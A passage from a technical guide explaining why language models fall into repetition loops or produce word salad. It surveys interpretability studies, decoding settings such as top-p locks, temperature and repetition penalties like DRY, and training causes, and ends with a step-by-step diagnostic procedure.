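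Many of the features that turned up repeatedly were associated with names, times or mathematics, so they may represent kinds of content that easily lead to repetition rather than repetition itself.

### Identical loops can have different mechanisms

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested whether the same repeated text always depends on the same parts of a model. They gave Pythia 1.4B, a small research model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82% of the time. For each of these natural loops, they made a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated text. The model continued the same loop, but now it had a pattern to copy from the start.

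Although the tokens were the same in both conditions, the model gave the continuation a high probability from the first cycle only in natural loops. In copied loops, the probability started much lower and rose sharply after the second cycle. The researchers had kept only natural prompts that led to loops, which may explain part of this gap.

The two kinds of loop also differed in which attention heads contributed and how strongly. In natural loops, most heads favoured the loop's next token at least slightly. In copied loops, a few heads favoured it strongly, most had little effect, and some favoured leaving the loop. Two heads contributed to both kinds of loop. In natural loops, their contribution rose sharply at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism can start a natural loop and the copying mechanism can then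 contribute as well.

This evidence is mostly correlational, because the researchers estimated which token each head's output favoured but did not remove heads to see whether the loop stopped. The conditions also differed less in a model with only 70 million weights. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that two identical loops have the same cause.

The difference also affected how loops responded to top-p sampling. When the prompt contained several copies, copied loops mostly kept repeating the same text even at high values of p. Natural loops varied more in what they repeated. A change of sampling settings that stops one loop may therefore fail to stop another that looks the same.

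### When a repeated word turns into unrelated text

When asked to repeat one word many times, some models eventually write something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract far more attention than their meaning warrants. The first token in the context is normally a sink, and this seems to help models write fluently.

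In Llama 2, attention heads in the first layer give more weight to other tokens than to the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, and this makes its activations distinguishable from those of other tokens. In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's activations, which cause later layers to attend to it more.

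A long run of one word can produce the same mark. Suppose 10 other tokens come first, followed by 1,000 copies of "poem", and a head gives them all equal weight. The first 10 tokens receive about 1% of the weight, and the rest goes to copies with the same value. The head's output is then almost the same as for a single "poem" at the start of the text. Later layers treat the copies as first tokens, and the model stops following its task.

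| Model | Approximate number of repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Yona and colleagues supported this explanation by switching off the sink neurons, which greatly reduced the unusually large activations. They also wrote a patch that holds a sink neuron at a normal value for every token after the first. The patch changed three models' scores on five standard tests by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. The explanation is incomplete because some words, including "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2 however often they were repeated.

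Attention sinks explain why a model may stop repeating a single word, but not why it keeps repeating one. Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem", wrote about nineteenth-century America, and soon began repeating sentences from that passage. Such unrelated text can come from training data, even if it looks like a leaked instruction. After 50 repeats of "as", Pythia 12B wrote an explanation of 3D printing that closely resembled a web page in its training set.

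### Removing repeated text from the model's memory

If earlier copies sustain a loop, hiding them from the model should help to stop it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoopGuard* using the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to recompute them. They found that some attention heads concentrate on the repeated text at the end of the context.

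Their software checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of very confident predictions. If at least two are present and a further check shows that the repetition is persisting, it deletes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of older text and some recent text from outside the loop. The user still sees the repeated text, but the model can no longer attend to it.

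The researchers tried this on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, with prompts designed to cause loops. (They call this set LoopBench, but it differs from the LoopBench in *Circular Reasoning*.) With the full cache, 93.5–100% of outputs looped. With LoopGuard, 1.3–2.7% did, and the average output shrank from about 2,400–2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500. Deleting parts of the cache continually, without waiting for signs of a loop, left 79.8% of outputs looping, so the timing and choice of deletions mattered.

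The software stepped in 4.8 times per output on average, so even with the low loop rate, the models often started repeating again after a deletion. Hiding the copies seems to stop a loop without removing whatever started it. The loop rate was also a lenient measure. Like the one in *DharmaOCR*, it left out loops that ended early, in this case those in outputs shorter than 2,480 of the permitted 2,500 tokens.

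The cache can also make loops worse. To save memory, some servers keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard others. During a loop, this tends to keep the repeated text. On one set of prompts, one such method raised the loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8% in Qwen3 and from 94.7% to 100% in Llama. These increases are small, but the rates were already close to 100%.

### Signals in the first few layers

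Repetition neurons and features are most common in the middle and last layers, but signs of a loop can appear in earlier layers. The residual stream is a running total to which each layer adds its output. Zhang and colleagues compared these additions from token to token. Their measure singled out layers 0–3 in looping outputs and layers 9–18 in normal ones. Outputs in which repetition was appropriate resembled the normal ones.

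To test whether the early signals affected the output, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair ended with a string of characters designed to cause a loop, and the other did not. They replaced selected first-layer activation values from the loop-inducing prompt with those from the normal prompt.

| Prompt | Change at the first layer | Outputs that looped | Average length in tokens |
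|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | None | 100% | 4,096 |
| Attack | Selected numbers replaced with normal values | 20% | 828 |
| Attack | Random numbers replaced with normal values | 60% | 2,462 |
| Normal | None | 0% | 11 |
| Normal | Attack's effect on selected numbers added | 0% | 2 |

Replacing the selected numbers stopped 80% of the loops, twice as many as replacing random ones did. Adding the attack's effect to normal prompts cut the answers short but never caused a loop. The early signals therefore contribute to these loops but cannot cause them alone.

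These early signals may also be specific to attacks. The two prompts differed only in the added string, so replacing activations in the first layer partly removes the effect of that string. Spontaneous loops have no such string, and this test cannot show whether the same signals cause them.

### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues made a more permanent change by editing the weights of four Gemma 4 models. Using one looping output from each model, they disabled the layers one at a time and measured how the probability of the loop's next token changed. Within promising layers, they estimated how much each neuron supported the loop. They then edited the neurons that seemed to support it most and kept the edits that worked best when the model wrote complete answers.

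Editing three neurons was enough in E4B, but 31B required edits to 1,062. The 26B model contains 3,840 small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token, so the researchers disabled three experts instead of editing neurons.

They tested the finished edits on six new prompts, running each prompt eight times with reasoning and eight times without, for 96 runs per model. They also made five random edits to each model, matched to the finished edits in size, type and location. The last column shows the average result of the five random edits.

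| Model | Chosen edit | Loops before | Loops after | Loops after a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three experts disabled | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| All four | | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 | 33.4 of 384 |

The total fell by 34 loops, but random edits also removed about 13. E4B and 31B provide the best evidence that the chosen neurons mattered. In 26B, editing the chosen experts worked no better than editing random ones. In E2B, the edit helped only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it raised the number of loops from zero to one.

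Four of the six new prompts were rephrased versions of prompts that the researchers had used to find the edits, and all 46 original loops occurred on those four. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on them before or after editing. The results therefore provide little evidence about other tasks.

The single-neuron edit in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* also worked less well on new runs. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops in the 128 runs used to choose it. On the 96 new runs, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five but causing three others. The two-neuron version in the table did better, but it lowered the share of correct items the model gave for the closed lists from 79.5% to 69.5%.

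The method for finding neurons was unstable too. The researchers repeated it on six looping outputs each from E4B and 31B, and the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had chosen to edit. Even when two outputs came from the same prompt, their top 100 neurons overlapped by an average of only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. The edits show that changing certain weights can reduce loops, but they do not identify a single mechanism behind loops or show that those weights were faulty.

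An output can also stop repeating without becoming useful. When the researchers edited 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, Liquid AI's detector no longer found repetition in 111 of the 181 outputs it had originally flagged. Only 57 of those ended normally, and the other 54 still ran to the token limit. The edit also caused 34 new loops.

With longer limits, the edits to the two larger Gemma models mostly replaced verbatim loops with self-correction loops. The researchers think missing knowledge may be responsible, since an edit that suppresses copying cannot supply an episode title the model doesn't know. They also disabled experts in the 26B model that seemed involved in self-correction. This removed some late verbatim loops but caused failures on prompts that previously worked, perhaps because the model uses the same experts to check ordinary answers.

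## Checking the decoding settings

An investigator should test the decoding settings first, because changing them takes seconds and leaves the model and the prompt as they were. If the decoding rule leaves too few tokens to choose from, the model may be unable to leave a loop. The output can become incoherent if the rule admits too many unlikely tokens or makes the right ones too unlikely.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* showed in 2020 how much the decoding rule affects repetition. The researchers had GPT-2 Large, an early language model, continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced repetitive text 73.66% of the time. Beam search, which develops several candidate texts side by side and keeps the most probable, did so 28.94% of the time. The rate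 was 0.36% for top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.28% for human writing.

Beam search is now unlikely to be the cause of repetitive or meaningless output in a chatbot. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have largely abandoned it for conversation and creative writing. Greedy decoding is still easy to turn on by accident, because many programs switch to it when the temperature is set to zero.

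### When a loop cannot end

Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as the loop's next token has the highest score. Sampling can pick other tokens, but Chen and Wang (2026) proved in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that top-p sampling can trap a model in a loop just as firmly.

Their proof relies on the fact that a verbatim loop is predictable. While the model stays in the loop, its context is always the same text with one more copy, so anyone with the model can calculate the probability of each further step without generating the loop. Suppose the loop is L tokens long and the context already holds n copies. The probability of completing one more copy is

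Q_n = q_(n,1) × q_(n,2) × … × q_(n,L)

where q_(n,i) is the probability that the decoding rule picks the loop's token number i. Starting from k copies, the probability of at least m more is

Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1)

Pure sampling draws from the full distribution. If each token in a ten-token loop has a continuation probability of 0.95, pure sampling completes another copy of the loop with probability Q = 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If Q stays the same for every copy, the expected number of further copies is Q / (1 − Q), or about 1.5.

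With top-p sampling at 0.9, the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.95, which is enough to pass the threshold by itself. The software therefore discards all other tokens and rescales this token's probability to 1. The same happens at all ten positions, so the loop runs until the output reaches its maximum length.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. In each row, all ten tokens have the same continuation probability.

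| Continuation probability | Further copies expected with pure sampling | With top-p 0.9 | With temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.2 | At most 1.3 | No end |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | No end | No end |
| 0.999 | 99 | No end | No end |

For any top-p threshold above one half, a position locks exactly when the continuation probability reaches the threshold. If the probability is lower, top-p keeps at least one other token. Pure sampling never locks a position, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

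The model can leave a loop if top-p keeps more than one token at any position. Suppose nine of the ten tokens still have a probability of 0.95, but the tenth has 0.85 and the next most likely token there has 0.10. Top-p now keeps both tokens at that position and gives the loop's token a probability of 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895. The model would write about 8.5 more copies on average before leaving the loop.

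Lowering the temperature can close that exit. If the software applies temperature T before a top-p threshold of p, a position is certain to lock once

ln(q / (1 − q)) ≥ T × ln(p / (1 − p))

With p at 0.9, the logarithm on the right is about 2.20. Multiplying it by a temperature of 0.7 gives 1.54, which corresponds to a continuation probability of 0.823. The token with a probability of 0.85 is above that value, so it now locks too.

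The order of the two steps differs between programs. Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default. llama.cpp, which people often use to run models on their own computers, removes tokens first, so the threshold stays at 0.9 whatever the temperature. The same settings can therefore cause a loop in one program but not in another, and reproducing a loop in different software requires copying the order as well as the values.

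Some programs use min-p instead, which keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With min-p at 0.1, the loop's token is the only one that can be sampled when it is more than ten times as likely as any other token.

### How often real models lock

Chen and Wang measured continuation probabilities in eleven open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model ordinary sentences and structured snippets, such as list items and code, repeated up to 200 times. Self-reinforcement soon pushed most of these texts past the threshold. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked after 5 to 71 copies. No text locked under pure sampling.

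Even without top-p, the model may reach the token limit before it leaves the loop, because its chance of leaving can be tiny. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy was about 10% in Llama 3.2 3B but only about 0.016% in Qwen3 8B. At that rate, Qwen3 would write more than 6,000 further copies on average.

Chen and Wang also had two models write 360 structured answers per setting, including JSON (a common format for exchanging data), tables and logs. The table shows how many answers looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

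| Settings | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings: temperature 0.6 with top-p | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no tokens removed | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no tokens removed | 24 | 0 |

Locks were impossible under the settings in the second row, yet most of the loops remained. The higher temperature made more difference, but Llama also produced fewer of the items that the prompts asked for. It produced 66.1% of them under the recommended settings and 46.7% at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed.

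In some models, switching from greedy decoding to sampling barely reduces repetition. *VideoSTF* (2026), a study of models that describe videos, found repetition in 61% of one model's outputs under greedy decoding and 60% under sampling. For reasoning models, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) concludes that a higher temperature reduces looping but doesn't correct the learning errors that cause it.

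### When a high temperature causes word salad

Raising the temperature too far replaces repetition loops with meaningless output. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how many tokens each decoding rule kept at every step. Top-p at 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2.

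A high temperature moves probability from the few likely tokens to the tens of thousands of unlikely ones. Each unlikely token has only a tiny share, so top-p admits a huge number of them before the total probability reaches the 0.9 cutoff. A judge model scored the opening passages of text from ten models at about 5 out of 10 when the temperature was 1. At a temperature of 2, the score under top-p fell to between 1 and 2, and the researchers describe the text as word salad from the first paragraph.

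The order of the steps also matters here. In one test on long structured tasks, two Qwen models scored 1% when the software applied a temperature of 1.5 and then top-p at 0.95. They scored 25% when it selected the candidate tokens before applying the temperature.

Work that needs exact wording breaks down at lower temperatures than prose does. Roush and colleagues tested coding agents (models that edit files and run commands by themselves) on 100 real software issues. With top-p at 0.9, agents based on Qwen3.5 9B solved 36 issues at a temperature of 1, one at 1.5 and none at 2. A single stray character or broken quotation mark could make a command unreadable. With top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits are close to the highest, the same model solved 51 at a temperature of 2. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, so it doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps.

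Gemma 4 31B was less sensitive, solving about as many issues under top-p as under the other rules at a temperature of 1.5. The researchers suspect that a built-in limit on the size of its logits keeps its distribution concentrated on a few tokens, but they did not test this separately.

A high temperature, especially above about 1.5, is a plausible cause of word salad if the sampler applies it before top-p. At a temperature of 1 or below, with a normal cut-off, another cause is more likely.

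### Why some penalties fail to stop a loop

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that the model has already used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes two common versions as one formula:

new logit = old logit − α × count − β × seen

Here, count is the number of times the token has appeared, and seen is 1 if it has appeared and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty, set by α, grows each time the token appears, while the presence penalty, set by β, stays the same after the first appearance. A multiplicative penalty θ, typically 1.1 to 1.3, divides the logits of tokens that have appeared by θ if they are positive and multiplies them by θ if they are negative. Like the presence penalty, it does not grow with further repetition.

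When a token would extend a copy of earlier text that is already n tokens long, DRY, the method from *Don't Repeat Yourself*, subtracts

λ × b^(n − a)

from its logit, provided that n is at least a. The usual values are 0.8 for λ, 1.75 for b and 2 for a.

Chen and Wang showed that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a position locks. Under top-p 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 raises this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961. That can let the model leave the ten-token loop at 0.95 but not the one at 0.999, which needs a penalty above about 4.7. The table shows how several penalties affect the loop at 0.999. It assumes that the loop's probabilities stay fixed, that each token occurs once per copy, and that the alternatives are tokens the model has not used yet.

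| Penalty | Amount subtracted from the loop's token | Does it free the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | 1 | No |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, if the logit is 20 | 1.8 | No |
| Frequency, 0.5, counting the last 64 tokens | At most 3.5 | No |
| Frequency, 0.5, counting the whole context | 0.5 for each copy | After 10 copies |
| DRY with its usual values, on plain prose | At least 70 after two copies | Yes |

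The two frequency rows differ only in how far back the software counts. By default, llama.cpp looks back 64 tokens. A ten-token loop fits into that window about six times, so the count soon stops rising.

Chen and Wang found the same pattern in ten of the eleven models. With a presence penalty of 1, 77–100% of the texts stayed stuck in a loop. With a frequency penalty of 0.5 over 64 tokens, 56–99% did, and with a frequency penalty over the whole context, none did. In Gemma 2 2B, the exception, even the weaker penalties got most of the texts out of the loop.

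A penalty that keeps growing eventually affects words the answer needs. In the structured-answer test, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens cut Llama's loops at the limit from 54 to 7, but it also cut the share of requested items that Llama produced from 66.1% to 43.3%.

### How a penalty can cause nonsense

The strength of the multiplicative penalty is hard to predict because the penalty treats positive and negative logits differently. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change which logits are positive and therefore change the penalty's effect.

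Suppose the correct next token is a comma that the model has used before, with a logit of 20, and the best alternative is an unused token with a logit of 17. The comma is about 20 times as likely as the alternative. A repetition penalty of 1.3 divides the comma's logit by 1.3, which lowers it to 15.4, so the alternative now leads. Logits of 0 and −3 would give the same ratio of probabilities before the penalty, but dividing 0 by 1.3 leaves it at 0, so the comma would still lead.

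In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) ran five models twice each, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Without a repetition penalty, the greedy outputs were identical. With a penalty of 1.3, 58–96% of the tokens differed. Without these shifts, 17% of the logits of already used tokens were positive in GPT-2, compared with 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. A penalty value that works well on one model can therefore be far too strong or too weak on another.

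Repetition penalties are especially likely to damage structured text because it has to reuse commas, brackets and quotation marks. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to fill in 200 real-world JSON templates. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. A penalty of 1.1 reduced this to 95.5%, and a penalty of 1.3 reduced it to 23%. Shortening the look-back to 64 tokens in llama.cpp lowered it further to 12%, apparently because the most recent tokens were often the ones the format needed again. Presence and frequency penalties subtract an amount that does not depend on the logit's sign, so they avoid the problem with the zero point, but they can still penalise punctuation that the answer needs.

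*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports a result that looks much stranger than invalid punctuation. The researchers asked Gemma 4 E4B to write a long Rust program 30 times at each of three multiplicative penalties. At 1.00 (no penalty) and 1.15, all 30 outputs at each setting passed their check. At 1.30, 22 outputs ran to the 4,096-token limit. Of these, 20 contained invented commands or other invalid code, and the other two were unclear.

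In one output, the model used the standard command "writeln!" several times and then switched to "writable!", which does not exist in Rust. The penalty also damaged ordinary sentences, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A user who saw that refusal might reasonably suspect tampering, although an ordinary decoding setting caused the error.

Gemma 4 31B produced clean programs at all three values. The researchers think the larger model scores the correct tokens further above the alternatives, but they did not measure the margins, and they used only one programming prompt. The test shows that 1.30 can ruin an output, but 1.15 may still cause problems in other tasks.

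A penalty can also change the kind of failure without doing much to fix it. The same researchers ran the unedited 31B model 48 times on three difficult list prompts, with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

| Outcome | No penalty | Penalty of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | 24 | 4 |
| List collapse | 2 | 9 |
| Still correcting itself at the limit | 6 | 17 |
| Finished normally | 16 | 18 |

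Verbatim loops fell sharply, but only two more answers finished. The smaller 26B model did benefit, and its normal endings rose from 14 to 29. In *VideoSTF*, a penalty of 1.3 reduced repetition from 61% to 10%, but the descriptions became less faithful to the videos.

### DRY and its weakness on structured text

*Don't Repeat Yourself* compared DRY with the older penalties on three models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights. It measured the share of steps at which the chosen token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had appeared before. This share includes harmless reuse, so it is not a loop rate.

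| Method | Steps that extended a repeated sequence |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Random penalties, applied as often as DRY's | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any four-token sequence | 4.3% |

DRY cut the rate by 47%, while the random penalties had almost no effect, so the improvement came from matching sequences, not just from disturbing the output. The outright ban prevented more repetition but reduced Llama 3 70B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%. With DRY, the score was 92.0%.

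To protect formatting, DRY uses sequence breakers, which by default are tokens containing a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. It never penalises these tokens, and it restarts its match after each one. In a test of structured writing, DRY penalised tokens that the format required at 28.4% of steps without sequence breakers and 1.2% with them.

The breakers also weaken DRY against loops in structured text. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker is g tokens, a match can never be longer than g − 1, and the penalty can never exceed

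λ × b^(g − 1 − a)

When a loop repeats short lines with four tokens between newlines, the longest match is three tokens, so the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4, even after a hundred lines. With six tokens between newlines, the maximum is 4.3, and with eight it is 13.1.

Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences at different intervals. Of the texts that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked under DRY with a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% did with one after every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked under DRY. DRY had the same weakness on the models' own writing. Across four sets of outputs, it reduced loops from 233 to 109, and none of the remaining loops had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker.

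Chen and Wang propose adding a *count term* that ignores breakers. For each possible next token, it counts how often that token has already followed the same 24 tokens that now end the text. After two occurrences it subtracts 0.8 from the token's logit, and each further occurrence triples the amount, to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. The penalty soon becomes large even for a loop of very short lines. They tried this on 1,800 structured answers from five models.

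| Added to the recommended settings | Answers containing a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

The count term still allows a loop to start, since it needs several copies before it acts, but it usually ends the loop quickly.

### What DRY costs in accuracy

The same researchers found that DRY can make a model worse at mathematics. They tested two models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, from the recommended settings.

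| Model and test | Score without DRY | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

Solving a mathematical problem step by step involves copying expressions from one line to the next, and DRY penalises even short copies. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Someone who saw only this error would have no reason to suspect a decoding setting.

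The nearly unchanged GSM8K score in *Don't Repeat Yourself* came from a much larger model, with DRY looking back only 1,024 tokens. When Chen and Wang used the same limit, Qwen's MATH-500 score recovered 5 points but remained 9.2 points below its score without DRY. The limit explains part of the difference, and model size and problem difficulty may explain the rest.

DRY also interferes when the user wants repetition. On prompts that asked for a sentence, paragraph or chorus several times, it cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On a stricter set of copying tasks, the count term alone recovered about half of the drop caused by DRY. But the count term would also have penalised at least one token in 38% of Qwen's structured answers that contained no loop.

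### The order in which to change settings

Before changing anything, the investigator should record the settings the software used, including its defaults. Hollows found that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, applied a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 by default. A setting may also not work as documented. In the version of llama.cpp that Hollows tested, a look-back value of −1 was supposed to cover the whole context but switched the penalty off.

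The next step is to rerun the prompt several times with the original settings to find out how often the failure occurs. The investigator can then make the changes below one at a time. After each test, the investigator should restore the original setting unless the change removed the problem, but penalties should stay off until the last step so that they don't affect the other results.

| Change | If the failure stops | If the failure continues |
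|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn off every repetition penalty | A penalty probably caused it, especially if the output had invented words or broken formatting | Penalties are not needed to produce it |
| 2. For word salad, switch to greedy decoding | Sampling was admitting unlikely tokens; check the temperature, the cut-offs and their order | The model ranks the wrong tokens highest, so the cause is outside the sampling settings |
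| 3. For a loop, raise the temperature to 1 | Greedy decoding or a low temperature was helping to sustain it | Low temperature alone does not explain it |
| 4. For a loop, also remove top-p, top-k and min-p | A lock was probably keeping the model in the loop | There is no lock; the model itself strongly favours the loop |
| 5. For a loop, try DRY or a count term | The treatment works, but the original cause is still unknown | The output may be a self-correction loop or have short lines that DRY cannot match |

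Turning off the penalties may make a new loop appear. In that case, the penalties were hiding a tendency to loop, and the investigator has to examine both the loop and the damage the penalties caused. Reading the outputs after steps 3 and 4 also helps, because word salad would pass a loop detector.

A new setting can stop a loop that the old setting didn't start. For example, top-p can keep a model in a loop that began because of a faulty template or a change to the weights. To test what started the loop, it is better to restart generation just before the first repetition, with the original settings and then with the new ones. If the loop rarely forms again with either, it may have started by chance during sampling.

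Someone who can read the model's probabilities can also check whether the stated decoding settings are accurate. Suppose a service reports pure sampling at a temperature of 1, and each token of a ten-token loop has a measured probability of 0.95 before any cut-offs. The chance of twenty more copies in a row would be about 1 in 29,000. A service that handles millions of requests will produce some outputs that rare, so the investigator should restart from the same point ten times. If the measured probabilities stay at 0.95, the chance that all ten runs complete at least five more copies is about 1 in 140 billion. If they all do, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation, and an undocumented default, a fault in the sampling code or a hidden change to the decoding is removing or suppressing the alternatives.

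## Checking whether training left the model prone to loops

If a loop continues under neutral decoding settings, the model gives the repeated text a high probability. Ordinary training can produce this tendency in a model with no fault and no hidden change. Researchers first attributed it to the way models learn to predict text, the structure of language or the training data. According to recent work on reasoning models, a model may also loop because it has learned how to go back over earlier steps but not how to take the next one.

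### Three older explanations

Models learn mostly by predicting the next token in existing text. At each position, this training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call this the likelihood objective. Welleck and colleagues thought it encouraged repetition because it trains the model on single tokens, not whole continuations. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), they proposed a second term, which *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives as

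unlikelihood loss = −Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers the tokens already in the context, except the correct next token. A token in the sum adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. Another version has the model write a continuation and penalises only the tokens that belong to a repeated sequence.

Fu and colleagues (2021) attributed repetition to high-inflow words, which many other words lead to with high probability. Text tends to return to such a word, and greedy decoding may then follow the same path out of it. As a remedy, they merged high-inflow word pairs into single units.

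Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argued that both explanations come down to repetition in the training text. They measured repetition as

rep-n = 1 − (different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences)

One study sorted the texts in five datasets by rep-2, the share of bigrams that repeat earlier ones, then split each dataset into six groups with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each group. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

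Repetitive texts may differ from others in subject or style, so the researchers also ran an experiment that kept the text the same. They used repetition dropout, which randomly hides repeated sequences from the model's attention during training, so the model has to predict the next word without relying on those earlier copies. A control version hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows results for Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

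| Training method | Repeated four-word sequences (rep-4) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.64% | 21.98 |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 28.35% | Not comparable |
| Unlikelihood, single-token version | 22.88% | 21.93 |
| Random dropout | 22.66% | 23.50 |
| Repetition dropout | 2.14% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.28% | |

The model with repetition dropout was still trained with the likelihood objective, so that objective alone doesn't explain the repetition. But the model also became worse at predicting real text, because earlier mentions of a word help predict when it will appear again. Hiding earlier mentions of words tied to a text's subject noticeably lowered the probability an ordinary model gave those words.

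Li and colleagues then tested repetition against inflow more directly. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive, which covered 8.1% of the training words, lowered rep-4 to 27.12%. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs raised it to 37.56%. This is good evidence that repetition mattered more than inflow.

The test of the likelihood explanation gave a less clear result. The researchers used a method that, like unlikelihood training, discourages words already in the context. It lowered rep-4 to 4.44% when applied to all such words, to 6.94% when applied only to repetitive words, and to 10.94% when applied to an equally large random selection. Even discouraging the random selection removed about two thirds of the repetition, so discouraging used words helps whether or not the training text repeated them.

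These experiments used small models, but training data also affected repetition in Llama 2 7B. Further training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced the model's rep-4 from 38.52% to 8.93%. Training on instructions made from Wikipedia text left it at 36.80%. This may help explain why ordinary chat models loop less than earlier models did, although the problem has returned in reasoning models.

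### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied nine open-weight reasoning models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Most of the models were distilled, meaning they were trained on text that a teacher model had written. The researchers used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

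An answer counted as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, 10 tokens at least 10 times, would have raised the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra answers checked were false alarms, such as answers that repeated a formula because the model needed it several times.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
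|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Trained on data from OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
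| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | The same, plus light reinforcement learning | 45% |

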